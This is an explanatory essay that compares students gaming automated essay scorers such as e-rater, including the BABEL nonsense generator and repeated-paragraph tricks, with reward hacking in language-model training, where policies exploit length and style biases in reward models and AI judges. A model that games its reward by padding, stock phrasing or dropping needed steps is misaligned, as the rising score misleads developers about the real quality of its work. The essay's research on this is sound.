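# Essay Scorer Gaming as a Precedent for Reward Model Hacking in Language Model Training

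## How essay scorers and reward models learn from human ratings

In automated essay scoring, a program called an essay scorer grades student writing. Developers fit the program to essays that human readers have already scored, then use it to grade new ones. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, has used an essay scorer since 1999. Essay scorers are attractive mainly because human grading is expensive. Language model developers build reward models in a similar way. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices so that it can score any new answer. They then train the language model further to produce answers that score higher.

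Students who want good grades tend to write what an essay scorer rates highly, and a training algorithm pushes a language model toward what its reward model rates highly. In 2001, about two decades before reward models became standard for chatbots, the testing organization ETS published a study of people deliberately trying to fool its essay scorer.

### Page's trins and proxes

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In his 1967 report on the project, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he distinguished between programs that simulate the human rating, without much concern for how the human arrived at it, and programs that analyze the essay deeply and accurately. Page started with simulation.

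Page coined two words for the difference. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as the aptness of the word choice. Computers of the time usually could not measure trins. A "prox" is a variable that the computer does measure, as an approximation or correlate of a trin. One example is the proportion of uncommon words, which a program can find by checking each word against a stored list of common ones. The more common terms today are "construct", for the quality a test is meant to measure, and "proxy", for the measurable quantity that stands in for it.

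For the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Page's group then guessed which countable features might correlate with those judgments and wrote routines to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer returned 30 proxes for each essay, including the number of commas and spelling errors, the average word length and whether the essay had a title. A multiple regression then found the weights that made the weighted sum of the proxes match the teachers' ratings as closely as possible.

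The weighted sum correlated with the teachers' judgments at .71, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best single predictors were the spread of word lengths, which correlated with the ratings at .53, and average word length, at .51. Average sentence length correlated at only .04. By May 1967 the group had raised the overall correlation to about .77.

Page also ran a stricter check, using weights from one set of 138 essays to grade 138 others by different students. Four teachers graded the second set too. Page printed the correlations among the five judges, labelled A to E, and invited the reader to guess which was the computer. Every pair correlated between .44 and .61, and Page concluded that for practical purposes nobody could tell the five apart. The result is real, but it is partly due to how loosely the teachers agreed with one another, since a program can easily match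 a panel whose own members correlate at around .5.

In a follow-up, eight English teachers rated each of 256 essays on five traits, and Page tried to predict each trait from the same 30 counts. He reached .71 for creativity and .69 for mechanics. None of the counts measures creativity directly. They predicted it because the students in this group whom teachers found creative also tended to use longer words, more commas and so on. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. Scrambling the words within each sentence would have left most of the 30 counts unchanged.

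### e-rater

The ETS scorer, e-rater, is a later and more careful version of the same idea. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) repeats Page's distinction and says that such systems do not read or understand essays as people do. V.2 uses ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two describe structure. "Organization" compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan of introduction, three supported main points and conclusion, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Two more measure the difficulty and length of the words. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each score level on the same question.

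The score is a weighted sum of these features:

$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{f_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

Here $f_k$ is the essay's value on feature $k$, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over a collection of essays. Each fraction measures how unusual the essay is on that feature, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much the feature counts. The constants $a$ and $b$ scale and shift the result so that the machine's scores have the same average and spread as one human reader's.

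The weights can come from a regression on human scores, as Page's did, or experts can set them by hand. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights did about as well across ten testing programs as weights fitted to each program. Organization and development generally received the most weight. The two vocabulary-matching features, which came closest to measuring what the essay was about, together received about 15 percent.

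### Reward models

A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been altered to produce one number instead of the next word, and it has no such list of features. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method.

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. For a given prompt $x$ they sample two answers, and a person picks the better one. Call the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. Many thousands of such choices make up the training data. The person never has to say how good an answer is, only which of the two is better, and so a formula has to turn choices into scores. The usual one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, though not always:

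$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ represents the model's adjustable weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would leave the probability unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a 3 on an essay rubric.

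Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the formula gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the order the person chose. The loss doesn't depend on why the person chose that answer. If people tend to pick confident answers, then wherever confidence and correctness go together in the data, scoring confidence higher lowers the loss just as well as scoring correctness higher.

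The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a language model to raise the score of a reward model fitted to human preferences. The language model in training is the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

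The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from a collection $D$ and over the policy's own answers to them, so the first term is the average reward. The symbol $\max$ means that the training algorithm looks for the weights that make the whole expression as large as possible. In the basic recipe, the reward model stays fixed during this stage.

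The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reference model that is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's answers. If the two models behave identically, the ratio is always 1 and the penalty is zero. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes a logarithm of about 2.3, so it needs roughly $2.3\beta$ of extra reward to offset the penalty. Developers choose $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

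The penalty is the same for a move toward better answers as for an equally large move toward padded ones. It limits how far the policy can drift from the kind of text the human judges saw, which is useful for reasons given below, but it adds no information about quality.

### AI judges on both sides

Developers can also use an AI judge, an existing language model prompted to grade or compare answers in place of a trained reward model or a human. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) distinguishes reward models, which are networks trained on preference pairs to compute a score, from AI judges, which give the score in their reply to a prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that training on AI feedback changes the policy's target from a compressed version of human values to a compressed version of another model's approximation of them, including that model's blind spots and verbal habits.

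Essay grading has gone the same way. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the move from Page's surface features to neural networks and then to large language models, most of which are simply prompted for a grade. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested language models on national school-leaving essays and found that they could apply the official rubrics reliably. It also notes that companies already sell "AI essay graders" to instructors. The evidence so far is mixed. According to the literature review in *Inside the Scorer* (2026), some studies find that language models' ratings hold up across thousands of essays under the statistical tests used for human raters, while others report demographic bias, failures under deliberate attack, or validity that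 varies with language and genre.

*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trains an essay grader by reinforcement learning, so the essay scorer is itself a policy trained on a reward. Part of that reward comes from AI judges that rate the grader's written feedback to students. The paper lists reward mismatch as one limitation, because different judges have different preferences.

The table pairs up the parts of the two systems.

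| Writing test | Language model training |
|---|---|
| Student | Policy |
| Essay scorer | Reward model or AI judge |
| Scores from human readers | Human choices between answers |
| Construct, such as writing ability | Intended quality, such as a helpful and true answer |
| Coaching and practice | Training to raise the reward |

These pairings are inferred from how the two systems work and are not findings from either field. Some rows match more closely than others. An essay scorer and a reward model are very similar, and where both are prompted language models they may be nearly the same program. Coaching and training are less alike, because a student may see only a few scores before an exam, if any, whereas RLHF computes a reward for every answer the policy samples and uses it to adjust the policy's weights.

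### What agreement with human readers leaves out

Researchers in both fields usually judge a program by how well it agrees with people. In essay scoring, they compare machine scores with human scores on essays the program has not seen. Benchmarks for reward models typically measure how often the model gives its highest score to the answer that people rated highest.

Attali and Burstein thought agreement with human readers was not enough to validate an essay scorer, even though they reported good results of their own. They note that a scorer that looked only at essay length would agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other, and nobody would call it valid. Agreement also can't easily show that one scorer is better than another, because the readers' own inconsistency limits how well any scorer can agree with them. They preferred to compare scores across different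 essays by the same student. Using data from nearly 2,000 students who had each written two essays, they estimated a correlation of .97 between machine and human scores after correcting for the unreliability of both. This is strong evidence that e-rater and human readers ranked those students in nearly the same way.

That agreement, though, is an average over essays those students wrote in their ordinary way, so it doesn't show how the scorer would treat essays written for the score. In Page's data, the number of commas correlated with quality at .34, and the regression gave commas a small positive weight. The correlation reflects students who put commas where their sentences called for them. A student who learned about the weight could scatter commas through a poor essay and raise the prox without improving the trin. Page could not have discovered this from ordinary essays, however many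 he collected.

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a grader called ACTA, which was trained on 26,095 real responses. On another 10,890 real responses, ACTA had an F1 of .98 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, with 1 as the maximum). But when given artificial responses that imitated three gaming strategies, it wrongly accepted 6 percent, 19 percent and 44 percent of them, respectively. Because these responses were artificial, the rates do not show how often real examinees would succeed. They do show that a grader with an F1 of .98 on ordinary answers can still be very poor at rejecting answers written to game it.

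Reward models have the same weakness. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models trained on identical data can behave very differently on a new kind of text, and concludes that good results on familiar text are little guarantee of good results on other text. RLHF makes this worse by moving the policy away from familiar text. According to Wang and colleagues, high reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The KL penalty helps because it limits this movement.

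### Gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. The word is common in testing. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the testing company Pearson, uses it for weak test takers who memorize ready-made passages to fool an automated scorer. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), an ETS study of a tool that generates nonsense, contrasts gaming strategies with "good-faith" essays.

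Reward hacking is gaming by a trained model, in which the reward rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls. The model need not intend to cheat, since an algorithm that raises the reward will produce gaming wherever that is the easiest way to raise it. Wang and colleagues write $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for the quality that developers want and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward, and attribute the problem to the gap between them, $r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$. Nobody observes $r^{\star}$ directly, so to show that reward hacking has happened, a researcher needs a second measurement that training did not optimize, such as new human judgments.

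*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) uses "reward gaming" instead of "reward hacking" because the latter also covers cases where a program tampers with the reward mechanism, for example by running code that changes it. Essay writers have no real equivalent, so the comparison with essay scoring applies only to reward gaming, where the writer changes the text but not the scorer.

Both terms describe cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs try to raise it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two problems. In Goodhart's problem, effort shifts from the qualities an evaluation misses to the ones it covers. In the second, which the paper names after the social scientist Campbell,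 a capable system produces work that is harder to evaluate. The paper presents its account of this second problem as a conjecture.

### How far the two fields read each other

Researchers on reward models have been slow to look at neighbouring work. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a position paper from Bloomberg, documents this for a field other than essay scoring. It covers evaluation metrics, the programs that grade machine translations and summaries to compare systems. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for keywords. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10 percent of the total, while almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model work. Keyword matching is crude, and Gehrmann advises caution about the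 exact figures, but the pattern held from year to year.

This neglect matters because the older field had something to offer. On a hard test of English-to-Chinese translation built for reward models, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters scored 86 percent, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 80. The metric did much worse than GPT-4o on Chinese-to-English translation, scoring 59 percent against 77.

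Gehrmann did not count essay scoring, and the paper cites no work on it. For essay scorers and reward models there are only examples, which show some contact between the two fields in recent years. *Rank-Then-Score* (2025), on essay scoring, cites Attali and Burstein and an early RLHF paper from Anthropic. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF widely known. Among papers on AI judges, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) cites essay-scoring datasets and the InstructGPT paper, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites a 1950 textbook on mental tests and an ETS report on validity.

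*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) has AI judges score essays repeatedly, then examines the judges for severity and the halo effect, as a testing specialist would examine human readers. The halo effect occurs when a general impression of an essay influences the marks for separate traits. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues for studying reward models together with the ranking programs of search systems, because all of them assign a single number to a text. Essay scorers also fit that description.

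The five papers that draw on both literatures study how accurately or consistently a program rates text. A separate body of work covers what students did to raise their scores and how testing organizations responded, and a paper can cite an essay dataset without discussing that work.

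## Why longer answers score higher

Human readers tend to give longer essays higher marks. A program fitted to those marks therefore rewards length, either through a word count or through other features that increase with length. Early reward models learned the same pattern from people's choices between chatbot answers, but several newer ones give long answers lower scores.

### How length enters an essay score

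Page included essay length in words among his 30 proxes, and the regression gave it a standardized weight of .32. With the other 29 proxes equal, the program would predict a score .32 standard deviations higher for an essay one standard deviation longer. For example, if the standard deviation was 100 words for length and one point for the teachers' ratings, it would predict a rating .32 of a point higher for a 400-word essay than for a 300-word one. In practice the other proxes would change too, because a student who writes another hundred words usually adds some commas, which also had a positive weight.

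e-rater V.2 has no feature for the number of words. Attali and Burstein took care to make its features relatively independent of length, which is why they divide each count of errors by the number of words in the essay. But length comes back in through "organization" and "development", which reflect the number of parts in the essay and their average length. Multiplied together, these two numbers give roughly the length of the whole essay, so the features carry much of the information in a word count. An essay with eight parts of 40 words each has 320 words. If the student stretches every part to 50 words, the essay grows to 400 and its development score rises, whether or not the extra words develop anything. Organization stops rising once the program has found three supported main points, but Attali and Burstein describe no such limit for development.

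Les Perelman argues against automated scoring in his chapter *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. He reports that in 2008 two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found that organization and development correlated so closely with word count that they could replace both features with it. In e-rater's model for seventh-grade essays, these two features received 33 and 20 percent of the weight, more than half of the total.

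Even the error rates depend partly on length. Many essays contain no errors of a given kind, which makes the rates awkward to handle statistically, so Attali and Burstein add 1 to every error count before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay of 400 words therefore has an error rate of 1 in 400, a quarter of the rate for an error-free essay of 100 words.

### Human readers and timed tests

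Developers could remove all of these features and still have trouble keeping length out of the scores, because human marks also correlate with length. That correlation is why the length-only scorer that Attali and Burstein warned about would agree so well with human readers.

Human scores followed essay length more closely when students had less time to write, according to figures Perelman compiled from reports by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, from a 2010 study by Milo Beckman, and from writing assessments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores (their spread around the average) when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. Because explained variance is the square of a correlation, these figures correspond to correlations of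 roughly .63 to .77 for 25 minutes, .45 for an hour, and at most .32 for 72 hours.

Perelman argues that students in a short test have to write at once about something they may never have thought about, and that their mark then depends largely on how much they write. To get readers to agree on marks, test makers after the Second World War gave every student the same question, gave readers a scoring guide, and severely cut the writing time. Readers became more consistent, but Perelman argues that much of this consistency comes from length.

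The figures come from different tests taken by different students, so they differ in more than the time allowed. Word limits also matter. Perelman cites untimed essays from a first-year psychology course, limited to 1,250 words, in which length explained only 1.7 percent of the variance in grades. If most students wrote close to the limit, their essays varied little in length, so length could not have explained much of the variance however much the graders valued it.

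The decline that Perelman treats as a sign of an artificial test is also what one would expect if a timed test measured fluency. Testing researchers, including Donald Powers in 2005 and Paul Deane in 2013, have argued that length partly reflects real fluency. A student who can write 400 connected words in 25 minutes probably doesn't have to stop over spelling or sentence structure, and has room to give reasons and examples. With three days to write, a slow writer can catch up, so length is a weaker sign of skill.

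This is a good reason for a human reader to give some credit to a longer essay written in the ordinary way, but a much weaker reason to build length into a scorer when students can learn how it works. Fluency makes essays longer, but students can also add length without becoming more fluent, and the BABEL generator produces long essays that are nonsense throughout.

### Reward models in 2023

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to human preferences collected by Anthropic and used it to score 4,000 answers. Longer answers received clearly higher scores. The paper suggests that the people who gave those preferences may themselves have favored longer answers.

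*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much length mattered in RLHF, using language models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack contained answers to technical questions, ranked by users' votes. RLCD's preferences were synthetic, created by prompting a language model to write better and worse replies.

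| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | .72 | .55 | .67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly, but the reward models favoured them heavily. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between each reward model's scores for the two answers in every training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when the human label favoured the shorter one. The reward models seem to have learned mostly from a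 minority of pairs that were easy because of length. An imbalance in the data can't be the whole cause, because on RLCD the correlation was still .62 after the researchers balanced the pairs by length.

They then measured how much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. To do this, they grouped answers from before and after training by length and compared the rewards within each group. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Answers of similar length scored barely higher after training, and 98 percent of the gain in reward came from the shift to longer answers. On Stack, only about half of the gain came from this shift, because answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had less room to grow.

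In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model altogether and trained the policy on this formula:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, and $L$ is a target length, which was 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and one of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The formula does not depend on the answer's content. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. On WebGPT, standard RLHF gained 8 points and the length formula gained 6. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the real reward model.

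Singhal and colleagues partly tested whether the simulated annotators simply liked long answers by taking eight answers from the untrained starting model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy, yet they won only 48 and 52 percent of the comparisons, so the annotators weren't just picking the longer text. The researchers guess that the KL penalty blocked easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, and the policy learned to write more descriptively instead. If so, length was a crude proxy that happened to produce some real improvement, at least by the annotators' standard. That gives little support to the idea that the reward model was adding a finer judgment of quality.

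### AI judges in 2023

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in AI judges. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a draw if the verdict changed. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and nearly always did so when the difference in length was large. This alone does not show a bias, since the longer answers could have been better.

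Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's choices with human ones, again from Anthropic's data. When people had chosen the longer answer, GPT-4 mostly agreed. When people had chosen the shorter one, it often picked the longer one anyway. Their measure of bias is a difference between two error rates:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose longer})$$

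A judge whose agreement with people did not depend on length would score zero. GPT-4 scored .328, which means it disagreed with the human choice 33 percentage points more often when the human had picked the shorter answer than when the human had picked the longer one. The older GPT-3.5 scored .428. The people in this data also tended to prefer longer answers, but GPT-4's preference was stronger than theirs.

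There were already exceptions. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment on summaries in which GPT-4 gave shorter ones higher marks for faithfulness and coverage. They also describe a test in which researchers padded lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude judged the padded list better more than 90 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so less than 10 percent. GPT-4 could evidently detect plain repetition and still favour the wordier of two ordinary answers.

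### Newer reward models and essay graders

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness in *One Bias After Another* by using grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias would have the same percentage in both columns.

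| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, simply followed the old pattern of scoring longer answers higher. When the solutions were similar in length, it did no better than chance, and it seemed good at mathematics only when the correct solution was the longer one. The four newer reward models were far better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but all of them did worse when the correct solution was long, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

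Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. The numbers in the table fall when a model scores a wrong answer to a mathematics problem above a right one. Tedium isn't a good reason to do that, even if the long rewrites were tedious and perhaps deserved lower scores.

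The reversal does not hold for every kind of text. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, reward still rose with length for all five models, with correlations from .27 to .61. Longer answers there may be better on average, so a positive correlation need not be a bias. Correlations among answers to the same prompt allow a closer comparison with the 2023 results, in which Singhal and colleagues found .55 to .72. When Fein and colleagues took 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only .10 across the five reward models. The gap is large, but it is not a clean measurement of progress because the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers.

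*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers a little more support for the change. An earlier Skywork reward model penalized length, and ArmoRM, another reward model, was close to neutral. Nadaf used only three pairs of texts and describes the results as directional.

AI judges that grade essays may also have reversed their preference for length. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the GPT and Llama families on more than 5,000 student essays. The models were given the scoring rubrics but weren't trained on human scores. In the collection for which the paper plots length against human scores, the higher-scoring essays were much longer. But the models tended to give higher scores than human readers did to short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, and lower scores to long, well-developed ones with minor spelling or grammar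 errors.

I would not call this a preference for short essays yet, because the models also avoided very high and very low scores. A grader that does this will overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones whatever their length, and the weak essays in this data were mostly short. The observation about underdeveloped essays comes from reading cases with large disagreements, which is a good way to find a pattern but not to measure it. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing short and long essays that human readers had scored the same. The models were also poor substitutes for human readers in general. On the essays with two human scores, agreement between the two readers was .72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no model's agreement with either reader exceeded .30.

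### What the two fields still share

Length can change the score from both essay scorers and reward models when quality stays the same, but the 2026 results rule out the claim that both are biased toward length. The direction of the effect depends on how the scorer came to weigh length. A regression fitted to marks for timed essays gives length a positive weight because the readers who marked them favored longer essays. Reward models are also trained on human choices, but developers can filter and rebalance the data before training, which can make the effect of length negative. An AI judge working from a rubric isn't fitted to essay marks, so there is less reason to expect it to treat length as a teacher would.

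Length carries some information about quality, so it is easy to overcorrect for it. Removing the length bias can also cause another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but made the policy overconfident.

The direction of a reward model's length bias determines how a policy in training would game it. A reward model like DeBERTa would encourage padding. One that penalizes length could encourage the policy to leave out steps that a student needs to follow a solution. A developer who watched only for longer answers would miss these omissions. So far, though, the evidence that newer reward models favor brevity over correctness comes from grade-school mathematics. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where there is often no answer key to show that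 the shorter text is wrong.

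## Vocabulary, stock phrases and nonsense that score well

Length is the easiest feature to add, but a writer can also produce most of e-rater's other features without the quality they stand for. In ordinary essays, long and rare words tend to come from students with large vocabularies. Words like "however" and "therefore" tend to mark the steps of an argument, and five paragraphs with three main points suggest that the student planned. None of this holds for a student who memorized the words and the plan beforehand.

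Chatbot answers have surface features of their own, and some of them resemble those of essays.

| In an essay | In a chatbot's answer | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "therefore" | Phrases that announce reasoning, such as "Solution" | They signal an argument whether or not one follows |
| Five-paragraph form | Headings, lists and other formatting | They make a text look organized |
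| Key phrases copied from the question | Agreement with what the user already believes | The writer hands back part of the prompt |
| Long and rare words | The style of a particular language model | Wording earns credit apart from content |
| No counterpart in e-rater | Confident tone | |

The pairs come from comparing the features, not from an experiment on both kinds of scorer. Connectives are a close match for reasoning phrases, but rare words are only a loose match for model style, because e-rater rewards unusual words while a reward model may reward a familiar style.

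### People who set out to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) had 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, try to write essays that an early version of e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including particular cue words that affected its scores. They asked each participant to write one essay of each kind for each of two questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate school applicants, and to explain why the scores would be wrong. Two trained readers also scored every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, without knowing what the writer had intended.

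The participants submitted 63 essays and made predictions about 54 of them. The table shows how far e-rater's score differed from the readers' average in the predicted direction, using figures from Powers and colleagues.

| Result | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 4 | 14 |
| Right by half a point | 6 | 4 |
| Right by 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
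| Right by 2 to 3 points | 5 | 3 |
| Right by 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

A half-point gap means little, since it appears whenever the two readers differ by one point and e-rater agrees with either of them. Even without those cases, 20 of the 30 essays scored at least a full point too high, eight of them by two points or more. Guessing would have been right about half the time at best, so the participants knew how to raise a score, but they did no better than guessing when they tried to lower one. This is probably because a writer can get a bad essay overrated just by adding the features that normally come with good writing, while an underrated essay has to be good without them.

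The readers' scores correlated at .82 with each other, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) found correlations of .76 to .80 between a later version of e-rater and a human reader on ordinary GRE essays, about as high as those between two readers. Improvements in e-rater may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably due to the different essays.

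Crude tricks produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and those of human readers. Some writers repeated the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph with its first sentence reworded, a few key words changed and the remaining sentences reordered. An annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers, notes that essays with repeated paragraphs or key phrases from the question were among those that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from readers. Participants also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Powers and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human readers.

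### Swapping in rarer words

A program can easily detect repetition, but rare words are a harder case because good writers use them too. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested whether a student could gain by memorizing a list of impressive synonyms. They replaced up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays, chosen at random by a program, with longer, rarer synonyms. According to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction of the scores rose.

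This result is reassuring about replacing a few words. In a 400-word essay, 5 percent is 20 words. If each replacement were three letters longer than the original, the average word length would rise by only 0.15 letters. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a writer fills a whole essay with rare words.

Human raters may give no credit for rare words themselves. For the master's thesis *Does Lexical Frequency affect rater judgement of essays?*, Ul-Huda (2019) had 14 raters score two versions of a 347-word essay that differed only in how common 23.5 percent of the content words were (content words carry meaning, unlike words such as "the"). The average scores did not differ significantly, although many earlier studies had found that essays with rarer words get higher marks. One explanation is that raters reward other qualities that usually accompany rare words. However, with one essay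 and 14 raters, the thesis could easily have missed a small effect, and Ul-Huda acknowledges that the change in vocabulary may have been too slight.

### BABEL

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a test that used essays of complete gibberish. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), a program that produces such an essay from one to three keywords. They met once a week and finished in four weeks, basing the program largely on the e-rater V.2 features that Attali and Burstein had published.

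BABEL's essays have long words, plausible transitions and sentences that resemble English. One that begins "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind" got a 6, the highest score. ETS researchers describe BABEL's text as grammatically well formed, but Perelman points to plain errors with articles and prepositions. He cites studies in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, caught only about 40 percent of article errors and 25 percent of preposition errors.

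To get scores, Perelman paid for web-based practice versions of the GRE's two writing tasks, an argument about a general issue and an analysis of someone else's argument. He submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays, and the nonsense scored well on both tasks. The scores for the pairs ranged from two 4s to two 6s, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6.

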